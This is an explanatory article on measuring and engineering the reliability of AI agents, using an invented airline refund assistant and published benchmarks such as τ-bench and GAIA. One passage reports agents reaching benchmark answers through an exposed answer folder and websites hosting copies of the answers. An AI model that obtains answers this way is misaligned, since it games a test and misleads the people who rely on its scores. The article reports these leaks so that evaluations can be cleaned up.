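# Reliability of AI systems in preset scenarios: redundant checks and adversarial testing

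## What reliability means in a preset scenario

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its stated function without failure, under stated conditions and over a stated period or number of tasks. The same definition applies to AI systems. A preset scenario is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the builders specify and test a system. Engineers also call it the operational envelope or operational design domain. For example, a self-driving car may be reliable on dry motorways by day but unreliable on a snowy farm track. Failures on the track do not contradict its makers' claim of reliability if that claim covered only the motorway.

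Making such a system reliable, or judging whether it is, therefore starts with the wording of the claim. In an invented example, an airline runs a refund assistant built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. The assistant reads a customer's request, checks the fare rules for the ticket, and issues or refuses a refund. It can consult the booking database and the fare rules, and it can send money through the payment system. Its vendor reports that it handled 97% of test requests correctly. The airline, which receives 10,000 requests a month, can conclude very little from the vendor's figure.

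### The parts of a claim

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence. Their definition of failure covers conduct as well as results, so it includes policy breaches, unauthorised actions, leaks of private data and unsafe use of tools. An assistant that pays the right sum has still failed if it opened a stranger's booking first. The envelope covers the intended users, the mix of inputs, the builders' assumptions about the tools, and the expected drift and hostile behaviour. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it can become outdated. If the airline changes the model, a tool or the model's standing instructions, it must record the change and retest whatever the change could affect.

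The vendor's 97% figure includes none of this information. Suppose the assistant gets 99% of simple tickets right and 79% of tickets that involve several airlines. If nine in ten test requests are for simple tickets, the average is 97%. If half the requests during a week of strikes involve several airlines, the average falls to 89%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

An average also gives every mistake the same weight. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. On that measure, an assistant that errs on 3% of requests, at an average cost of €20, loses the airline €6,000 a month. One that errs on 1%, at an average cost of €400, is more accurate but loses the airline €40,000. Pan and colleagues also point out that severity tends to be heavy-tailed where AI systems take actions, so most failures do little harm and a few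 are catastrophic. A test of modest size may easily include none of the catastrophic ones.

A count of failures means little without the number of opportunities to fail, known as the exposure. Pan and colleagues analysed "disengagements", occasions when a self-driving car under test left autonomous mode, on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high, at 0.593 compared with Waymo's 0.083. This comparison still depends on what is counted, since a dangerous manoeuvre is not recorded as a disengagement if nobody takes over.

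### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build critical systems distinguish between failures, faults and errors, which are interchangeable in everyday speech. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out the usual definitions in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A failure is a departure from the system's specified or expected behaviour. Its cause is a fault, such as a broken component or a design oversight. The fault leads to the failure through an error, which is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system. If the airline's fare-rule store still holds last year's rules, that is a fault. When the assistant consults the store and marks a non-refundable ticket as refundable, the system contains an error. The failure occurs when the refund goes out.

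For a preset scenario, it helps to narrow "specified or expected" to "specified", so that a failure is an outcome or action that breaks the written requirements, whether or not the final answer is right. Otherwise two people can count different numbers of failures in the same log. Machine-learning researchers use "error" more loosely for any wrong step or output, which is its meaning in "random error" and "systematic error" below.

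Engineers may be able to correct an error before it causes a failure. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, fault avoidance keeps the system from entering an erroneous state, while fault tolerance detects an error and corrects it before it spreads. If neither works in time, failure management steers the system towards a safe failure, for example by halting a faulty train or holding a doubtful refund for a clerk. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for machine learning, because developers shape the system's behaviour by experimenting with a limited set of examples and cannot inspect its workings in detail. They prefer to place simpler, better-understood guards around the learned system. Others rely on careful training and examination of the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby see some merit in this approach but complain that its followers often assess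 the possible harms unrealistically.

### Random and systematic error

The distinction between random and systematic failures, which comes from the safety of industrial equipment, most affects the choice of remedy. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* quotes the definition of a random hardware failure in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems: it occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it, according to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014). A technical report quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* states that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 when certain conditions hold.

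Software does not wear out, so on these definitions the failures of an ordinary program are systematic. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next even though nothing has worn out or changed. For AI systems it is therefore more useful to classify errors by whether they recur. A random error appears on some runs of a task and not on others, while a systematic error recurs whenever the same conditions do, even if nobody yet knows what those conditions are.

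That last clause causes most of the trouble in practice. Suppose the airline refunds a ticket in full if the customer cancels at least seven days before departure, by the calendar at the departure airport. The booking database gives departure times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A flight that leaves Los Angeles at six in the evening on 14 June leaves at one in the morning on 15 June by UTC. A customer who cancels at noon on 8 June has missed the deadline by a day, but the assistant subtracts 8 from 15, gets seven, and issues the refund. The fault occurs only when a flight leaves a western airport late in the day and the customer cancels six days before departure. The failures affect perhaps one request in 200, and they look random in the airline's log because they involve different customers, routes and weeks.

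Someone who mistakes repeatable errors for random ones will choose the wrong remedy. If each run had an independent one-in-200 chance of going wrong, two runs would both go wrong on only one request in 40,000, and comparing them would expose nearly every error. The date fault makes both runs go wrong on the same one request in 200, so comparing them exposes nothing. The airline has to change the design and convert the times before the assistant counts the days. An engineer can also make the opposite mistake and spend weeks looking for the trigger of an error that has none, when a second run and a comparison would have caught it.

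One test is to replay the failed request, say, fifty times. If the assistant gets it wrong every time, the error is systematic. If it gets it wrong three times, the error looks random, but it may still be systematic, because the replay may not have reproduced the condition that caused it. For example, the database may return incomplete records when it is busy, and the engineer may have run the replay at night. Many errors fall between the two. A confusing phrase in the request may raise the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to 40%.

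The kind of error also affects how far a measured failure rate can be trusted. According to a note in IEC 61508, quoted by a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, failure rates from random hardware failures can be predicted with reasonable accuracy, but those from systematic failures cannot, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee. For example, the refund assistant's failure rate of one in 200 depends on how many people cancel evening flights six days ahead, and a new summer timetable could double it.

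### Writing the scenario

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, reports that current AI applications generally lack any specification of expected behaviour, which makes their hazards very difficult to analyse and limits what testing can achieve. Specifications are hard to write even for conventional systems. Bloomfield and Rushby write that assumptions about a system's environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering, and an ambiguous sentence in the specification can cause faults in every component that engineers build from it. The airline might write the following specification for the refund assistant.

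| Entry | What the airline writes |
|---|---|
| Users | Passengers who have signed in and hold a booking; travel agents go to staff |
| Inputs | Typed messages in English or Spanish, including muddled, angry and untruthful ones; no attachments |
| Tools | Booking database, fare-rule store and payment system, each in a named version |
| Permissions | Read the signed-in passenger's own booking; pay up to €500, once per booking, to the original card |
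| Conditions for stopping | A tool fails twice; the message and the booking disagree; the rules give no clear answer |
| Severity classes | Minor: a late or clumsy reply. Serious: a wrong refusal, wrong advice or a wrong payment. Critical: money or personal data goes to a stranger |
| Declining to act | Success if a stopping condition holds, failure if none does |

The limits in the permissions entry need to be enforced by software as well as written down. Pan and colleagues recommend describing the system's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority as if it were untrusted software. The model may fail to follow an instruction never to pay more than €500, but a limit inside the payment system applies whatever the model writes.

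"Wrong advice" belongs in the severity classes because a reply can do damage before any payment. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. An airline that defined failure only by payments would not have recorded that error.

A careless choice about how to count cases where the assistant declines to act does the most harm. If every referral to staff counts as success, an assistant that refers all 10,000 requests is rated perfectly reliable even though it is useless. Counting every referral as failure gives the builders a reason to make the assistant guess. Pan and colleagues count it as success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or hands the case to a person. The airline can make that checkable by tying it to the written stopping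 conditions and publishing the share of referrals next to the failure rate.

Pan and colleagues apply a stricter standard to reasoning, counting a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. The principle is sound, since a system that reaches the right refund by a wrong rule will presumably get the next ticket wrong. But it is hard to apply to language models because, as Pan and colleagues caution, a model's fluent account of its reasoning may be written after the fact and have no bearing on how it reached its answer. The airline can check the process more reliably by requiring actions that leave a trace, such as having the assistant fetch the current rule for the ticket's fare before it pays.

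With these entries settled, the airline can make a falsifiable claim that, over 10,000 requests a month in this scenario, this version of the assistant completes at least 99.5% without a serious or critical failure and refers no more than 10% to staff. It would set a separate, much lower limit for critical failures. For comparison, airliner makers design for catastrophic failure rates of about one per billion flight hours.

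### Failure mode and effects analysis

The next step is to ask how the system could fail to meet the claim. Engineers can do this before anything goes wrong by using failure mode and effects analysis, a method from reliability engineering. They list how each part of the system can fail, what the effect would be, how anyone would notice, and which control would prevent or limit the harm. Three rows for the refund assistant might look like this.

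| Part and failure | Effect | How the airline would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fare-rule store returns a superseded rule | Wrong refunds and refusals for every customer on that fare | The rule in the log is older than the latest revision | Block any decision that rests on an out-of-date rule |
| The payment system answers late and the assistant pays again | The customer receives two refunds | Two payments appear against one booking | The payment system accepts one refund per booking |
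| The model believes a customer who falsely claims that a manager approved an exception | The airline refunds a non-refundable ticket | The log shows a payment with no matching rule | A separate program compares each payment with the fare rules before money moves |

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures by the level at which they occur, and the failures in these rows occur at different levels. The stale rule is a failure of a technical component. The double payment arises in the operational loop, where the system acts, observes the result and acts again. Without a limit on retries, this loop can do harm even though each step looks plausible. The bogus exception is a failure of conduct, because the assistant spends money that nobody authorised. The remaining level covers failures in networks of AI systems and their governance, including weak oversight.

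A part-by-part list can miss faults that arise from how the parts interact, as the date fault shows. The database correctly returned UTC and the assistant correctly subtracted one date from another, but the airline still paid the wrong customer. Bloomfield and Rushby call such cases system failures, in which the components meet their own requirements but interact in a way that nobody anticipated. A partial remedy is HAZOP, a method in which engineers use a list of guidewords to ask what might happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may call for additional guidewords such as "is a lie" or "is biased". An engineer who asks what "wrong" could mean for a departure time may well think of time zones, but this isn't guaranteed. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that even the best methods of hazard analysis are imperfect and depend on the skill of whoever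 uses them.

### A robot with a 96% success rate

The same entries help in reading other people's figures. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 10 November 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots and listed reliability among its improvements. The company had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, an Apollo 2 humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed and placed them in the matching containers, with a 96% success rate. A second model tracked the workflow while the new one moved the arms and hands.

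A 96% success rate on a real line with loose metal parts is impressive evidence of capability, but it falls well short of establishing reliability. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as still a proof of concept. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line, as 凤凰网 notes, so the 96% could represent 24 successes in 25 attempts or 9,600 in 10,000.

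Neither outlet reports what counted as a success. If each bracket counted separately and a container takes twenty, the robot would fill only about 44% of containers without a mistake (0.96^20, assuming errors are independent), compared with 96% if each full container counted as one attempt. How to interpret the 96% also depends on whether a second attempt counted, whether a technician could step in, and how many of the failures were dropped brackets rather than wrong brackets sent on to a car.

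Other percentages from the launch are also hard to interpret without definitions. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) gives the model's success rate as 30% to 100%, depending on the task. Gasgoo and 凤凰网 present the same percentages as improvements on earlier models. If these are relative improvements, a 100% gain means the success rate doubled, so the earlier model succeeded at most half the time on that task. 凤凰网 also reports a score of 99.5% for resisting "jailbreaks", prompts meant to bypass a model's safety limits. That score is for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, so a Mercedes engineer could not apply it to the robot on the production line.

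### Redundancy and adversarial testing

After stating the reliability claim and listing the likely failures, engineers can reduce the failure rate with two kinds of methods. Redundancy means adding runs, versions or checks so that one error does not make the whole system fail. It is a form of fault tolerance and does not remove the underlying fault. It works best on random errors, because a second run will probably not repeat the first run's error. Adversarial testing means searching for inputs or conditions that make the system fail, whether or not a real attacker exists. It suits systematic errors, which recur under the same conditions, so once a tester finds the trigger, engineers can trace the cause and change the design. For example, a tester who tried departures close to midnight in every time zone would find the airline's date fault in an afternoon.

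The division is not strict. A redundant check, such as a separate program that calculates the refund deadline from the local timetable, would catch the date fault before anyone knew it existed. But if that program took its departure times from the same database, and its author also forgot about time zones, it would approve all the wrong refunds.

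## Measuring whether the system behaves the same way each time

A single success rate doesn't show whether errors recur, which engineers need to know before choosing between running the system a second time and searching for what triggers the errors. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many evaluations of AI agents (language models that take actions through software tools) report only the average success rate, too often from one run of each task, and few state the number of runs. If an airline's assistant fails on 5% of requests in a single-run test, the airline can't know whether the same 5% would fail tomorrow.

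### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose the airline is choosing between two refund assistants, A and B. A has a 95% chance of getting each request right. B is always right on 90% of requests and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the rest. Both average 95%, so they look the same in a test that runs each request once.

Running each request several times shows the difference between systems A and B, which both succeed 95% of the time on average. A has a 95% chance of success on every request, while B always succeeds on nine tenths of requests and succeeds half the time on the rest. If the airline runs each request five times, the probability that all five runs succeed is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, for A and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5^5, or about 0.90, for B. If the airline can find out what the requests that B sometimes gets wrong have in common, it can send them to staff and trust B with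 the rest. It can't do this with A, because A might fail on any request.

Researchers write the probability that all k runs of a task succeed as pass^k. The better-known pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If a task succeeds with probability p on each independent run, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score for a set of tasks is the average across them. The two measures are equal when k is 1, and the gap between them widens as k grows. Pass@5 is above 0.99 for both assistants. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick out the good attempt, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A refund goes out on the first attempt, so pass^k is more useful to the airline because it estimates how often k customers with the same request would all get the right answer.

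Testers must estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training customer-service agents, uses a formula from Yao and colleagues (2024). If a task succeeds on c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The matching estimate of pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22, while pass@5 is 1, because only two runs failed and any group of five must include a success. The choice of formula matters when runs are few. In this example, raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 0.33 instead of 0.22.

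People also misread and miscompute pass@k. It describes repeated attempts by the current system, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that it neither predicts nor limits what further training could achieve. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) illustrates the error of entering the individual checks on one program into the formula as if they were separate runs. In its example, two hypothetical agents each submit one program that passes 40% of its checks. The misused formula gives a pass@5 of 0.976 for the program with ten checks and 1.000 for the one with five, although each agent made only one attempt.

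### Scoring repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) set out a fuller procedure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, released in February and revised in June. The procedure covers consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and starts with five runs of every task under the same conditions. Where the provider allowed it, the team set the model's temperature to zero to reduce randomness in how it picks its words. Runs can still differ because of small differences in how servers do the arithmetic.

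Outcome consistency measures whether the runs agree. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed, because results vary most in that case. The score is 0.36 at a success rate of 0.8 and 0.04 at 0.6, so a single failure in five runs lowers a task's score by nearly two thirds. Over a very large number of runs, assistant A would score 0.81 and assistant B 0.90.

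The formula also counts steady failure as consistent. On a test of airline customer service, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, succeeded only 20.5% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.761, according to *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The refund assistant with the date fault would score 1, because every run sends the same wrong refund. A high score therefore rules out random error but not systematic error.

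Comparisons of published figures need to account for which version of the formula produced them. According to the team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the February version used a variance estimate that was too large whenever the runs disagreed. The software then set the resulting negative scores to zero, so four successes in five scored the same as three in five. In February the team reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. With the corrected formula and a slightly different set of models, the tracker's averages range from 0.55 to 0.87.

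Two further measures compare how an agent reached its result in different runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the refund assistant checks the fare rule before paying on Monday and after paying on Tuesday, it does well on the first measure and worse on the second. Auditors would care about that difference even if both refunds were right. But variety is an advantage in a brainstorming tool, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that its developers leave these measures out.

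Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of tool calls vary between runs. For each resource, the team divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and raise e to the power of minus that average. If the average ratio is 0.5, the score is e^−0.5, or about 0.61.

### Changing the conditions

Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions change. The team tests it by running the tasks again with one thing altered, and computes

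R = min(accuracy under the change / original accuracy, 1)

An assistant that falls from 95% to 76% when customers word their requests differently scores 0.80. The cap at 1 means that an agent gains nothing by doing better under the change. The team calculates the ratio separately for three kinds of change:

- **Instructions.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes five versions of each task with the same meaning, imitating real users' abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences.
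- **Data formats.** The test software renames fields and changes how tools present their results. A departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, for example.
- **Tool faults.** Each call to a tool has a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests.

The fault test is milder than it sounds. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes an error to the agent. All three retries fail only about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent meets an error on roughly 2% of its calls. A high score for fault robustness is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles faults well.

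The ratios can also mislead. If new wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, its accuracy stays the same and the ratio is 1. A weak agent can also score 1 because it has little accuracy to lose. The wording test also assumes that GPT-4o preserved each task's meaning. The team instructed it to do so, but the filter they describe removed only leftover formatting and versions shorter than ten characters. If a version dropped a detail the task needed, the resulting failure would count against the agent.

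### Stated confidence

An airline could tolerate a fair number of errors if its agent flagged the doubtful cases. To test this, the agent is asked to rate its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100 after each task. Better methods of estimating confidence exist, but many need access to the model's internals or labelled training data, and a business that rents a model usually has neither.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. The team sorts the tasks into bins by confidence and computes

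P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in a bin, N the total, ȳ_b the bin's success rate and c̄_b its average confidence. In a perfectly calibrated system, 80% of the tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed.

Discrimination asks whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. The team takes every possible pair of one success and one failure and counts the share in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The Brier score combines both qualities:

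P_Brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c − y)²

Here c is the confidence on a task, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Most textbooks define the Brier score as the squared error alone, but Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1, so higher is better.

One assistant can be better calibrated than another but worse at discrimination. Suppose assistants C and D each get 80 of 100 requests right. C reports 80% confidence every time. D reports 90% on the requests it gets right and 40% on those it gets wrong.

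| Score | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination (ties count half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.96 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline decide which requests staff should check. D's confidence is too low when it is right and too high when it is wrong, but all its mistakes score below 50%, so the airline could catch them by sending every request below that threshold to staff.

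### Graded violations

Since a system can break a rule and still produce the right result, the team grades conduct separately. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for breaches of rules on matters such as identity checks and correct payments. Compliance is the share of tasks without a breach. For tasks with one, the team gives the worst breach a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, and defines the harm score as 1 minus the average weight. The safety score is then

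1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

which is 1 minus the probability of a breach times its average severity. The team takes that product from the classical formulation of risk by Kaplan and Garrick (1981). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a safety score of 0.96 on the airline test even though it broke a rule on about 6% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

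### What the Princeton team found

The June version tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and software checks each answer against a stored one. In τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, the agent does customer service work, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The June version uses 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

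Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability made only small gains over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and slight on GAIA. The tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give figures for two later models that can be compared with Claude 3 Haiku's.

| τ-bench airline, 26 tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
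|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The gain in reliability looks small partly because of how the team built the overall score. Claude 3 Haiku fails four tasks in five and still gets 0.70, because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. Across all 15 agents, average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, so almost any progress will look slow.

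The separate measures are more informative. Outcome consistency has barely kept up with accuracy on τ-bench, and on GAIA a less accurate agent can be more consistent. The tracker's *Agent: GPT-5.5* shows that GPT-5.5 gets 62.8% of GAIA's questions right, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. The weakest agent on *Benchmark: GAIA* gets only 12.9% right but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, mostly because it gets the same questions wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and they suggest this is because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

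Most agents coped well with tool faults and new data formats, but many did worse when the wording changed. On GAIA, robustness to rewording ranges from 0.66 to 1.00. The team argues that a slight misreading does little damage on τ-bench because it offers few valid sequences of actions, whereas misreading a GAIA question can send the agent on the wrong search. This is mildly encouraging for the refund assistant, whose work looks much more like τ-bench.

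Calibration has clearly improved, but discrimination has not always improved with it. According to *Provider: Google*, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model is better at estimating how often it succeeds but worse at telling which of its answers are wrong. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, setting aside low-confidence tasks worked no better than setting aside tasks at random. An airline could not have relied on most of these models' confidence to decide which doubtful refunds to send to staff. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, although recent models broke fewer rules overall.

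### How the measurements go wrong

A benchmark can itself be faulty. Cuadron, Yu, Liu and Gupta, in *SABER* (2025), found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, so the Princeton team kept only the other 26. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes answer keys that listed the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the airline's policy forbade, and tasks that involved dates that had already passed. Accuracy rose when the team dropped these tasks. Calibration also improved, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. A wrong key can even raise it, because a task that no agent can pass produces the same result on every run.

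The team found that agents tested on GAIA could reach the answers by three routes. The software gave agents access to a folder containing the answer file, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents had gone to websites hosting copies of the answers. The team closed all three routes for the final version. It also found that agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing, so failures caused by the test setup had counted against the models. According to *TAU-bench Airline*, the Princeton group removed a τ-bench agent from a leaderboard in December 2025 over a similar leak, because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

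Too few runs make a system look more consistent than it is. If a system is equally likely to succeed or fail at a request, five runs will all give the same result one time in 16. Its outcome consistency will average 0.2, although the true value is 0. With three runs, the results will all match one time in four, and the average will be 0.33.

The tracker's current τ-bench figures appear to rest on three runs per task, although the paper specifies five. GPT-5.5's 79.5% accuracy matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, which is three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The consistency scores also fit three runs. If so, GPT-5.5's results varied between runs on five tasks and GPT-5.2's on six, so the two models' outcome consistency differs by only one task. The 19-percentage-point increase in accuracy is much harder to attribute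 to chance, but 26 tasks are a weak basis for ranking models on consistency.

Whether a run passes can depend on the threshold the tester chooses. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each run and counts 0.75 or above as a pass. It ranked models by the share of tasks they passed on all three runs, then repeated the ranking with other thresholds. Thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 hardly changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89, but at 0.90 the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.74. This is a reason for the airline to define failure before anyone sees the results.

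The model that grades violations can also be wrong or inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and list human checks as future work. For now, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judges the behavior of agents built on much stronger models. The airline could avoid much of the problem by using software to check what it can, such as whether a payment exceeded the fare, and having staff grade a sample of the rest.

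The results apply to a whole agent, which includes the model and the software that gives it tools and returns their output. The team used one agent design for each benchmark, and another might give a very different profile. Accuracy varied widely between designs on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5*, but 42.22% and 33.33% with two other designs, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The lowest score came from the general-purpose design that the team used for GAIA. These accuracy scores don't show how consistency would change, but an airline choosing a model from the tracker would be unwise to assume that its reliability will carry over to the airline's own software.

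### Does capability bring reliability?

One objection is that these measurements may soon be unnecessary. A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report full confidence every time. On this view, developers should make models more capable, and reliability will follow.

In the appendix to their paper, Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make a separate measure of consistency unnecessary, but they reject this argument for anything less. Current agents are well short of perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two systems with equal accuracy can fail in different ways, as the arithmetic in the example of assistants A and B shows. One can fail on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can identify and exclude, while the other fails on a different set each time. A system with high benchmark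 accuracy can also do much worse when the wording of the tasks changes.

The reply leaves open how much accuracy would be enough. In *New Paper*, a summary of the February version for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. For the airline's 10,000 monthly requests, those rates mean between ten failures a month and one every ten months. They acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to follow that line, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Their data stop too far short of 99% to test this expectation.

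The tracker's newest models date from April and May 2026, so it can't show whether consistency lags behind accuracy in the latest systems. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for some later models on 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 46.28% to 58.31%, while pass^20 rose from 11.75% to 46.89%. If GPT-6 Astra had a 58% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. It must therefore succeed almost every time on nearly half the tasks and fail often on the others, much as assistant B does. On this benchmark, consistency improved much faster than accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it always lags behind.

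The same results are also evidence against judging reliability by capability alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came second on pass^20 but fifth on average success. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs (pass@20), more than any other model, but solved only 17.60% in all 20. A buyer who chose by average success or pass@20 would have misjudged which system would do the same job correctly every time.

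## Why the same system gives different answers

When repeated runs of a request give different answers, the possible causes, from easiest to hardest to rule out, are random word choice, rounding that depends on how busy the server is, bugs in the software that runs the model, and faulty chips. Engineers need to rule them out in that order because variation from the earlier causes hides the later ones. For example, while the model is still choosing words at random, they can't tell whether a faulty chip also changed the answer.

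### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, a step known as sampling. A token with score z_i has the probability

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Suppose the refund assistant has written "This ticket is" and scores three possible next words.

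| Next word | Score | T = 0.2 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refundable | 2 | 99.3% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| non-refundable | 1 | 0.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| partly | 0 | under 0.1% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

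A single randomly chosen word can determine the rest of the reply, because the model generates each word based on the ones before it. Once it has written "non-refundable", it will probably go on to justify a refusal.

An engineer can test for this cause by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Cohere's *Predictable Outputs*, a guide for developers, says that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may change them. Some providers restrict these settings. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when they use Claude Fable 5.2, and some values return an error. An airline that rents this model may therefore be unable to run the test.

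A system's answers can vary even at temperature zero, where it should always choose the option with the highest score. Anthropic warned in its developer reference in September 2025 that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.0, and engineers who run open models on their own machines see the same thing.

### Rounding and server load

The explanation starts with how computers add. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds away the rest, so the order of a sum can change its result:

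(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer would need 22 digits to store the sum in brackets. It has room for about 16, so the 0.1 disappears before the subtraction. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of its scores.

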